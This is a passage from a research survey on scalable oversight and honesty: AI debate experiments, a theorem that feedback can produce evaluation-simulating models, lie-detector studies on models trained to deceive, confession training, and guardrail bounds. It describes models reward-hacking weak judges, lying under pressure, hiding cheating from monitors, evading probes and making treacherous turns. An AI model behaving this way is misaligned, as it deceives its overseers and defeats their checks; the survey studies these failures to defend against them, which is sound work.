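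Retraining the agent during use is meant to guard against a treacherous turn, in which the agent starts giving worse answers once they matter. Debates about those answers should catch most of them, and training should then correct the agent. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error it makes in the meantime is as harmful as possible. With an error rate of 1%, about ten of an agent's 1,000 actions will be bad. Sabotage that requires 50 bad actions is then very unlikely to succeed, but the safety argument fails if one is enough.

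The authors don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques, and they expect the most dangerous systems won't be in low-stakes settings. They hope a carefully confined system could help with the research needed to make later ones safe. In a separate list of open problems, the UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* asks whether anyone can detect that training has stopped short of the best play, and whether anyone can limit what a system does in the share ε of cases where it errs.

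*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after it has been built, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, because they plan the training and the setting together. But most of their evidence is still hypothetical.

### Does debate work in practice?

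Most debate experiments test whether a debate helps a judge, without training the debaters to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did train them, to test whether debate prevents *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the control condition, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate condition, it also read a short critique, which the model being trained wrote in the role of an opponent. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

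| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key instead of a judge | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, training with a critic kept accuracy near its peak for many more steps. Without a critic, the model kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell, because it was getting better at persuading the judge to accept wrong answers. The added stability would be valuable to developers who have no answer key and so can't tell when to stop training.

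The result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critiques became much longer and won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. They think debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

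Kenton and colleagues also gave the model prompts meant to make it misaligned. Training still raised its accuracy, and training with debate raised it more. This is mildly encouraging about exploration, although a model with its own reasons to hold back might resist training more than one following a prompt.

A critic doesn't always help the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that weights both kinds of answer equally. In the other two, it made no measurable difference. The critics in those two pairs were no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judges tended to summarize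 the criticism without checking it. Letting the debaters reply to each other had no measurable benefit in any pair. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a critic that knows no more than the judge is unlikely to help.

With human judges, the results are positive but modest. In the experiments reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people chose which of two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development was true. In the basic experiment, reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only somewhat better than guessing. The starting figure is below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken view of the topic. Hearing from a single AI adviser, who might be arguing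 for either statement, didn't help (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When the final question was about a related point instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall may be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, and that AI judges given human-like personas reached 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for people. It isn't yet clear when an AI judge can safely replace a person.

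### Lying and being wrong

All these experiments measure accuracy. When the mathematics model gives a wrong answer, it may have made an honest mistake, or it may have worked out the right answer and given another. Checking the answer against the key doesn't show which happened. In experiments that assign each debater a side, the debater defending the false statement might even believe it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to measure lying separately. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, repeating each question five times and then rewording it. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated the answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated both sides before an AI judge, and were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This supports the claim that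 lying is harder, at least if consistent answers are a good sign of belief. However, when another AI model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated the insincere ones higher in quality, especially for clarity and relevance.

The researchers also let the models choose which side to argue after reading a description that suggested the judge would disagree with the models. The models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to favor over the one they believed. Nobody had trained these models to win debates, so such training might change which side they choose. Whether it would make them more sincere depends on whether they would win more often by arguing for what they believe than by agreeing with the judge.

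## Whether feedback on answers can produce honesty

A debater who argues for whatever the judge already believes may be doing what the reward encourages. Better judges and questions would reduce the problem, but Friedl and colleagues prove that they can't guarantee honesty. If training depends only on a model's behavior, and the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training, the model may be dishonest even if all the feedback it received was correct.

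### The weather reporter as a diagram

The proof uses *causal influence diagrams*, which are drawings of situations where someone makes a decision. A circle represents a fact about the world, a square a decision, and a diamond the reward. An arrow from one circle to another means the first fact influences the second. An arrow from a circle to a square means the decision-maker knows that fact when deciding.

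In the weather reporter's diagram, arrows run from sunshine to the measurements. Arrows also run from the measurements and the question to the square where the model chooses its answer. The reward depends on the question, the measurements and the answer. It is 1 if the answer matches the relevant measurement and 0 if it doesn't. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because nobody measured the sunshine.

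A distribution shift, such as the jammed wind gauge, changes the rule that determines one of the facts and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. A model is *robustly capable* if it gives the answers with the highest expected reward after any such change. No real system is that capable, but the assumption lets Friedl and colleagues ask whether a model that never fails through incompetence might still be dishonest.

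The paper separates honesty from truthfulness by using one diagram for the world and another for the model's beliefs about it. A truthful answer matches the world, and an honest one is the most probable answer according to the model's own diagram and the information it has. For example, a football referee wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes. If he therefore ignores their correct signal and disallows a good goal, his decision is wrong but honest.

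The two diagrams must contain the same variables, which removes the problem of translating between a model's concepts and ours. The theorem also assumes that the model never misreads its inputs. Dropping either assumption would make honesty harder to define, so the theorem covers a relatively easy version of the problem.

### When feedback rewards honesty

Suppose a checker who is never wrong gives a model a reward of 1 for each true answer. If the model assigns sunshine a 70% probability, its expected reward is 0.7 for answering "sunny" and 0.3 for answering "cloudy". The honest answer, "sunny", therefore has the higher expected reward, even on days that turn out to be cloudy.

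Random mistakes don't change this. If the checker misjudges one day in ten at random, "sunny" pays

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

and "cloudy" pays 0.34. Predictable mistakes are another matter. Suppose the checker assumes that every windy day is cloudy. On a windy day that the model believes is sunny, "cloudy" pays 1 and "sunny" pays nothing. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every robustly capable model is dishonest. It becomes an *evaluation simulator*, which answers with whatever the evaluator will conclude. ARC's human simulator is the case in which the evaluator is a person.

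The more encouraging result is that honest answers are exactly the true ones for capable models with enough information. "Enough information" here means that the model's evidence settles the answer with probability 1, so the result does not cover a model whose readings make sunshine only 90% likely.

### The theorem and its proof

Now suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. The impossibility theorem concerns any training strategy that rewards agreement with the evaluator, under two further conditions:

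- The evaluator would be wrong in at least one situation outside training.
- The strategy is *indifferent* between models that behave optimally in training. For all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Such a strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

The proof compares the goal of giving *b*, the answer that the evidence makes most likely, with the goal of giving *e*, the answer that the evaluator will accept.

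Honest goal: reward 1 if the answer is *b*, otherwise 0

Simulator's goal: reward 1 if the answer is *e*, otherwise 0

In training, *b* and *e* are always the same, so the same answers are best for both goals. A model that always pursues the simulator's goal therefore gets a perfect score, and its behavior in training doesn't distinguish it from an honest model. The strategy favors neither model, so it may produce this one. When the evaluator is later wrong, *b* and *e* differ, and the model answers *e*.

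For example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. A model trained on these labels then receives code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The model will label this code incorrect if it learned to predict whether code is correct, but will label it correct if it learned to predict the engineer's label.

This is ARC's vault problem in a form that applies to many training methods. Changing the questions, the algorithm or the reward won't help unless the change makes one of the conditions false.

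### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem doesn't establish how often training goes wrong. It would still hold if 999 of 1,000 training runs produced honest models and nobody could tell in advance which run would fail.

Friedl and colleagues derive the theorem from a lemma that isn't specific to honesty: if two goals lead to the same behavior in training, training may produce a model with either goal. By the same reasoning, correct labels can't guarantee that an image classifier will recognize cats in new photographs, yet classifiers often do. The problem is worse for honesty than for cat recognition, because the competing goal is easy to describe, gets a perfect score, and fails on the questions people most need help with.

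The theorem's weakest condition is probably indifference, because real training methods have biases that don't depend on behavior, such as a bias toward simpler networks. If someone showed that one of these biases reliably favors direct reporters over simulators, the theorem would no longer apply. Christiano tried to create such a bias by penalizing complexity and computation time, but his first count of bits favored the simulator.

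The theorem also doesn't cover training that uses a model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a direction for future work. One such method trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognize lies, and then rewards the model when the probe detects none. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, even simple probes can detect 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, but training a model against a lie detector can teach it either to be honest or to evade the detector. The model may learn to exploit the probe's mistakes as it would a human evaluator's.

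### What debate and LawZero can answer

Friedl and colleagues don't discuss debate, but their theorem applies to it because debate trains models on a judge's verdicts. Proponents of debate can reasonably reply that simulating the judge is harmless when the judge is right. If hearing both sides leads the judge to the truth on every question that comes up in use, the simulator and the honest model give the same answers. The prover-estimator theorem is meant to establish something close to this. The reply fails where debate misleads the judge, for example through a bias that the judge shares with most people.

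Proponents can also keep training the model while people use it, so that it faces fewer situations it wasn't trained on. They promise only a low error rate, which the theorem allows. But they need evidence about the error rate on questions where the judge is unreliable, and the judge's verdicts can't provide it.

The separate result about predictable mistakes doesn't strictly apply to debate, because it assumes that the model's answer affects only the reward, and a debater's arguments also affect what the judge believes. But a debater that can cause mistakes has more to exploit than one that can only predict them.

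Friedl and colleagues say that their results cover LawZero's Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers, so this isn't a dispute between rival camps. LawZero's best reply is that nobody grades the predictor's answers. A simulator that departs from the posterior on any permitted question would score worse on LawZero's objective J, so the two goals would no longer do equally well on it. Bengio and colleagues add that the prior and the data already fix the posterior, so generalizing to new questions requires better optimization rather than more data.

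But even with a suitable J, real training can check only a limited number of questions. Two predictors that agree on those questions and differ elsewhere would get the same measured score, so they would be tied again. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are improbable rather than impossible, so their safety argument is compatible with the theorem.

### Testing whether models say what they believe

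Experiments on how often feedback produces honest models need a way to establish what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* compares a model's answers with and without pressure to lie. Each of its 1,500 examples includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie, for example by asking it to write publicity for someone. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the neutral answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count a contradictory answer under pressure as a lie.

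Of ten leading models in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6% of examples) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that a model can score well on a test of facts while readily contradicting its own beliefs.

The labels are imperfect. When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterward, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, and its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in one of the six types of example, the benchmark includes no questions about belief because the prompt itself states the facts. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed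 to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical case, in which the model is assigned the role of spokesperson for a company that has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination. The model tells a customer that the packaging was defective, but it might be either lying or playing a character.

For the theorem, a more serious weakness is that MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, so a model that hides a belief in both counts as honest. An evaluation simulator might pass easily, because it could give the same false but plausible answer with or without pressure. MASK measures whether models give in to pressure, which matters, but the theorem is about a different failure.

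### Detecting lies in models built to lie

Another approach is to build models that lie, then try to detect the lies and make the models more honest. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers did this with 32 models. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study, general training in honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65% across five test settings. When asked separately, the models could also distinguish their own lies from honest statements. They rated the lie as more deceptive in 82% to 88% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

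This suggests that honesty can spread from the training questions to others, as the theorem allows, but a rate of 65% is far from reliable. It is also unclear how many of the false statements were lies, because the study counted a false statement as a lie if the model held the contrary belief in any context, even if that belief played no part when the model made the statement.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, argue that this standard is too weak. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, but it might also have come to believe it is green or learned the sentence as a reflex. Anthropic has reported that training on invented documents sometimes makes a model actually believe something false and sometimes doesn't. Cooney and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examined seven families of models that others had trained to deceive,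 and for most found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. The researchers' summary of the paper also reports that Llama 3.3 70B, a popular base model, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar secrets on 17% to 27% of the questions.

They therefore trained 13 models and looked for each belief in the model's behavior. One was meant to believe that its user is a woman. When she asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, and mentioned her sex in its written reasoning. When she asked directly whether it knew her sex, it denied knowing. On new tasks that required using the belief but didn't ask about it, models of this kind acted on it 60% to 78% of the time.

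The researchers then compared four lie detectors. Each detector's score in the table is the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest statements, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Detector | What it uses | Score on trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | The model's written reasoning | 0.82 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Internal activity, with a follow-up question about lying | 0.65 |
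| Earlier probe | Internal activity | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Yes-or-no probabilities on irrelevant follow-up questions | 0.50 |

When the researchers instructed ordinary models to lie, the last three detectors had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85, and all four did better on more capable models. The "Did you lie?" probe also worked well on a model that was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's sex. Training the model to lie seems to have made the probe fail.

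The reasoning judge scored high partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can include only lies that are detectable in at least one way, because they must detect a hidden belief somehow to show that a model holds it. They conclude that current detectors may be useful alongside other checks but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

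Training better detectors has proved difficult. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labeled examples of lies and honest answers in 12 settings, then trained models on half of the kinds of lies and tested them on the rest. On the familiar kinds, the chance of rating a lie as more deceptive than an honest answer rose from 60% to 95%. On new kinds it stayed at 70% to 75%, barely better than asking a model without this training. Linear probes can do even worse. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* describes a contest in which each of five probes got at least one new dataset backwards, rating honest statements as more deceptive than lies.

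Hopkins and colleagues established beliefs much as MASK does, then had GPT-5 review the labels, and it changed about a quarter of them. In one setting, a model chose an answer because someone had marked it with a star, then gave a plausible justification that never mentioned the star. The part of the network that writes the explanation may have no access to whatever made the choice. If so, the model believed its explanation, and a lie detector should not flag it, even though it looks like a lie about the model's reasons.

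### Training models to confess

Researchers have also tried giving honesty its own reward. In 2025 OpenAI trained models to write a confession after each answer, and scored the confession separately so that admitting a fault didn't lower the reward for the answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the confessions rarely failed to report misbehavior. In one experiment, a model learned to fool a weak grader into accepting text with the wrong number of words per line. As training continued, the grader caught fewer of these failures, while the share that the model confessed rose to 100%.

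That is encouraging, because the same model learned to deceive through one output and tell the truth through another. However, the researchers did not repeat the experiment without the reward for confessing, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed. They also checked only whether a confession mentioned misbehavior they already knew about, and assumed the model knew about it too, without measuring its beliefs. In their broader tests, they found no deliberate omissions even before the training, so the improvement there may reflect more thorough confessions rather than more honest ones.

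Another method trains models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Models trained this way became much more willing to reveal secret objectives that researchers had given them. The objectives were in the prompt, so the researchers had good evidence of what the models knew. But that also means they could have checked every confession against the prompt, which they couldn't do with knowledge that only the model has.

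*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a removable set of extra weights that are switched off while the main model answers, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behavior. This separation doesn't remove the tie in the theorem, since a reporter trained on people's judgments might still learn to predict those judgments.

The size of the rewards matters as well. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) mathematically models an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each programming task it completes, though some tasks are impossible without cheating. Penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects makes the agent hide it. If developers also reward honest reports that a task is impossible, and check some of them, concealed cheating spreads at first but may then give way to honest reports. Suppose the monitor catches 20% of concealed cheating and the penalty is 1. Cheating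 then yields 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so the reward for a correct report has to be greater than 0.6. Developers can get honesty this way only about facts they can at least sometimes check.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies tests the theorem's central case, in which the feedback is entirely correct and the evaluator has a blind spot that appears only later. Testing this case would require a model that demonstrably knows something the evaluator will get wrong. Cooney and colleagues' translation test shows how to establish this without asking the model directly. Researchers would reward honest answers only on questions the evaluator gets right. They would then ask questions in the blind spot and count how often the model reports its own belief and how often it gives the evaluator's mistaken answer.

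*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* recommends testing natural failures to elicit latent knowledge by training one group of models on true answers and another on false ones. If the false answers were predictable mistakes by the evaluator, theory would already lead us to expect capable models in that group to learn to repeat them, so the new information would come from the group trained on true answers.

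A single honest model would be weak evidence, but if 300 independently trained models all turned out honest, researchers could be 95% confident that this kind of training fails less than about 1% of the time. They would also have to vary the gap in ability between model and evaluator, because the experimenters must know the right answers and future users may not. If models stayed honest as the gap widened, the risk described by the theorem would be remote. If simulators became more common, debate, LawZero's design and any other method that relies on feedback would need an additional way to favor honest models.

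## How rare dangerous predictors are among accurate ones

Honest and dishonest predictors can get the same feedback on their answers, so developers who train one model can't tell from its record which kind they have. How much this matters depends on how common each kind is among accurate predictors. If one in a few thousand is honest, developers could train many and build a system that is reliable as long as one of them is. If dangerous predictors are extremely rare, developers could train a single model and use it. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of both plans, but each depends on a proportion that nobody has measured.

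### One honest model among many

Suppose developers have a group of models that all did well in training. When every model gives the same answer to a question, the system returns that answer. When the models disagree, the system outputs "I don't know", refers the question to a person, and drops every model whose answer differed from the person's.

This is a simple case of *KWIK* ("knows what it knows") *learning*, a framework from Li, Littman and Walsh's *Knows What It Knows* (2008). According to *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015), a KWIK system must never answer wrongly, so it has to recognize every question it might get wrong while still answering a fair number of the rest.

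The guarantee is easy to prove. Suppose one model always gives the answer the person would give. The system never drops that model and never answers unless that model agrees, so every answer the system gives is right. Each time the system asks the person, it drops at least one other model, so with N models it asks at most N − 1 times. A dishonest model can force the system to ask the person, and is then dropped, but it can't make the system give a false answer.

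Following the majority would use fewer resources but be less safe. Each time the majority was wrong, at least half of the remaining models would drop out, so a group of 12,000 could make at most 13 mistakes, but a single mistake may be enough for a treacherous turn.

"Right" here means matching what the person says. If someone feeds the vault's camera a false picture, the person will say that the diamond is safe, and the system will drop the direct reporter for disagreeing. So the scheme is better suited to the target in Christiano's reply, accurately predicting what someone would say, than to ARC's. It also needs adapting when the models give probabilities, since one surprising outcome doesn't prove a forecast wrong. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, showed that Bayesian prediction can work within the KWIK framework,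 with guarantees as good as the best then known.

### Estimating the share of honest models

*How likely is a random AGI to be honest?*, which appears to be by Jessica Taylor, first considers a naive estimate that such a scheme would need about ten models. Ten might be enough if the models have already coped with several changes of context and none of them would make a treacherous turn. In the worst case, every successful model pursues some goal of its own, and developers need enough models that at least one has a goal compatible with answering important questions honestly.

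The post estimates how common such goals are from the share of human concepts that concern honesty. It guesses that 10% of human concepts are social, that 5% of those concern cooperation, and that 5% of those concern honesty:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025

That is one concept in 4,000. If models' goals were distributed like human concepts, one model in 4,000 would be honest. The chance that *n* independent models include no honest one would be 0.99975ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

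*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99975 ≈ 12,000

About 12,000 models would give a 95% chance of at least one honest one. If an AI system devoted only 3% of its thinking to human concepts, as the post supposes it might, the share of honest models would be about one in 133,000, and developers would need about 400,000 models for the same chance. But some concept of honesty might be useful for the system's own purposes, which would raise the share. The post tentatively concludes that the rarity of honesty is not a fundamental obstacle, at least for developers willing to collect millions of answers from people.

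The post states that many of its numbers are made up. A more basic problem is that having a concept doesn't imply having a goal about it, just as everyone knows what Tuesday is but people rarely have goals that concern Tuesdays. The calculation also assumes that the models are independent. If there is a 50% chance that something in the shared training method makes every model dishonest, no number of models can raise the chance of getting an honest one above 50%. Training a leading model from scratch 12,000 times is unaffordable, and 12,000 cheap variations on one model would be far from independent.

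The system might drop even an honest model, since the simple rule above eliminates a model after a single mistake. As the post points out, KWIK learning assumes that one of the predictors makes the best possible use of the evidence, which no reasoner with limited computing power can do.

### Whether the honest model is simpler

Christiano suggests in his reply that honest predictors may be more common than this. A dishonest model also has to work out the correct answer, so the honest predictor is, he writes, "just a subset of the malicious reasoning". For programs with loops, however, the honest predictor may still need a longer description.

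The argument can still give a lower bound on the share of honest models. Suppose each extra bit in a model's description halves the chance that training produces it. Any dishonest model becomes honest if we add an instruction to output the correct answer from wherever the model computes it. If the instruction takes *k* bits, the new model is at most *k* bits longer, so honest models are at least 2⁻ᵏ times as common as dishonest ones. A 12-bit instruction gives at least one honest model for every 4,096 dishonest ones, close to the estimate from concepts. A 5-bit instruction gives at least one for every 32, and about 100 independent models would then be enough.

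Both suppositions are unproved. Nobody has shown that training large networks produces models in proportion to their simplicity in this sense. It is also unclear whether a short instruction could locate the correct answer. A scheming model might use its goal to decide what to think about at each moment, and might not reach the correct answer without it. The reply recommended formalizing the argument for the easy case first. The argument gives good reason to doubt that honesty must be rare, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how common honesty is.

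### Imitation that asks for help

Later work relaxed the rule that a single mistake eliminates a predictor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a system that learns to imitate a person in a world that never restarts after an error. The system has many models of the person and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the person acts.

The system considers only the leading models. A model qualifies if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. With α = 0.2 and three models at 60%, 30% and 10%, the first two qualify, because 30% is more than a fifth of 90%, while 10% is less than a fifth of 100%. For each action, the system uses the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and it asks the person with the remaining probability.

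For example, suppose the system is learning to imitate a harbormaster.

| | Close the harbor | Keep it open | Ask the harbormaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 30% | |
| Second model | 50% | 50% | |
| System | 50% | 30% | 20% |

As long as the true model is among the leaders, the system is never more likely to take an action by itself than the harbormaster is to take it. So a dishonest model among the leaders can make the system ask more often, but can't make it do something the harbormaster wouldn't.

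Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the leaders forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is its prior probability. *w* has the same role as the share of honest models in the earlier estimate. If *w* is 0.00025, α has to be below 0.0000125 for 95% confidence. They also prove that the system asks less and less often. An event that would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge also remains unlikely with the system in charge, provided the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

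The toy example has a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and about half a million models of how she chooses. Each client quits if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of roughly 12,000 restaurant requests each, the system asked the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. The theorem guarantees far less. If all the models start with equal weight, it would allow the system to ask at every step for about 10⁵⁰ steps. The proof shows that the system eventually asks less and less often, but it performed this well because the example is simple.

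The guarantee also requires the true model of the person to be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. To choose α, developers have to estimate *w*, but the paper gives no general method for doing so. An initial period of watching the person usually helps, since models that predict badly lose weight and the true one gains it. But it provides no evidence against a model that predicts perfectly until the answers matter.

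### Cautious estimates of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to predicting harm. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world. All the theories fit the data and one is correct, but nobody knows which. A vote fails if the member with the correct theory is outvoted. Using the highest estimate of harm from any member is safer, because the correct estimate can't be higher than that.

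A real committee would include some implausible theories, so plausibility has to count too. One rule is to multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then use the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 90% and predicts harm with 1% probability, while another has a posterior of 10% and predicts harm with 50% probability. The products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the system treats the risk as 50%. An average weighted by posterior probability would put it at 5.9%.

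This rule is safe once the true theory has the highest posterior. The theory with the largest product then has a posterior no higher than the true theory's, so it must predict at least as much harm as the true theory does. If the data are independent samples from an unchanging source, the true theory's posterior eventually becomes the highest and stays there, but nobody knows in advance how much data this takes.

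For data that may change over time, Bengio and colleagues use the highest estimate of the chance of harm among the leading theories, selected with α as in the imitation paper. Their proof uses the fact that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. There is thus at least a 95% chance that the true theory's posterior never falls below 5% of its prior. If α is below that level, this keeps the true theory among the leaders. A malign hypothesis of the kind that is a concern with the universal prior could then block harmless actions, but it couldn't get a harmful one approved.

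The method can also help with ARC's problem. Consider two theories of the variable that is supposed to record harm. Under the first, it means that harm has occurred, and under the second, that the instruments have recorded harm. The theories make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the instruments, so no earlier evidence can separate them. But with a small enough α, both are very likely to stay among the leading theories for as long as the instruments work. If tampering also counts as harm under the first theory, the system can refuse the first action that would tamper with the instruments, without settling which theory is right. This avoids the tie in Friedl and colleagues' theorem, which is an advantage over choosing a single predictor.

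This approach can make a guardrail too cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated ten-lever gambling machine that explodes if a payout is too high. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns each, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also low winnings. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one. With values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging over all the theories.

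In the earlier example, where *w* was 0.00025 and α had to be below 0.0000125, a theory with about one part in 80,000 of the total weight could block an action. The less probable the true theory is under the prior, the more strange theories the system has to take into account. The paper leaves open how to limit this overcaution, how to compute the posteriors, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in an imperfect estimate of risk.

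### LawZero's bound

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues rely on the other plan, training one predictor and arguing that it is unlikely to be dangerous. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The limit applies to the whole series of answers. They use the Bayesian posterior to measure how likely the harm is, so a hazard that the posterior doesn't capture doesn't make a predictor dangerous by this definition.

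Training involves chance, so we can ask how probable it is that the predictor is dangerous after *t* steps. The bound is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two terms, we sort all possible predictors into bands by their score on the training objective J, so that each band contains predictors about equally far from the posterior.

- R_shell describes predictors before training, when their settings are random. It is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band.
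- C_bad describes what training adds. At every step and in every band, the fraction of dangerous predictors is at most C_bad times what it was before training.

Write Prₜ for probabilities after *t* steps and Pr₀ for probabilities before training. The chance of a dangerous predictor is the sum over bands B:

Prₜ(dangerous) = Σ Prₜ(dangerous | B) × Prₜ(B)

By the definition of C_bad, this is at most

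Σ C_bad × Pr₀(dangerous | B) × Prₜ(B)

By the definition of R_shell, that is at most

C_bad × R_shell × Σ Prₜ(B) = C_bad × R_shell

because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band at the start, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

The proof doesn't rely on anything specific to honesty, Bayes' rule or neural networks, so it would work equally well for any other property of a predictor, such as a bias toward even numbers. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once the assumption about C_bad is granted. Formally, that assumption requires only that C_bad be finite. If one predictor in a million is dangerous in every band, C_bad = 1,000,000 satisfies it even when training makes every predictor dangerous, but the bound is then 100%.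 The bound's usefulness therefore depends on whether the two terms are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect a small C_bad mainly because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause. Training could still favor dangerous predictors, but only if they happened to share some feature that it favors for other reasons. This is a good argument that training won't actively search for ways to cause harm. It is a weaker argument that harm won't arise by accident, since a shortcut that improves most predictions might also make the predictor underestimate one kind of harm.

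In the bands that matter, R_shell depends on the fraction of dangerous predictors among random networks that predict nearly as well as a trained one. Random settings almost never produce such networks. An ordinary random network is very unlikely to carry out a complicated plan, but it is also useless at prediction, so we can learn very little from it about how often the capable ones are dangerous.

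### Ten thousand errors with one cause

Bengio gave an early version of the argument for rarity in a 2025 talk, using Go as an analogy. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes about 100 moves, a random player wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He argued that predictors able to pursue difficult goals take up a similarly tiny part of the space of possible predictors.

The 2026 paper applies this to a mental-health chatbot with a predictor as its guardrail. Suppose that seriously harming 100 healthy users takes 100 harmful replies to each of them, and the predictor has to judge every reply safe. That makes 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of them, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make them all is

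0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the number could be much larger. Suppose one predictor in a million has a single internal mechanism that produces all 10,000 errors. The fraction of dangerous predictors is then at least 10⁻⁶, however rare the errors are in the other predictors. If training multiplies that fraction by up to 1,000, the bound rises to one in 1,000. If training multiplies it by up to a million, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

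The illustration's probability of 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ corresponds to about 66,000 bits, which assumes that each error must be specified separately. A rule such as "treat harm that builds up slowly as unlikely" would cover most of the errors and might take far fewer bits. The rule could be an ordinary bias that the predictor might share with many people, with no hidden goal or malice involved. Similarly, a Go player who finds one good move will probably find the next, because the same skill produces both.

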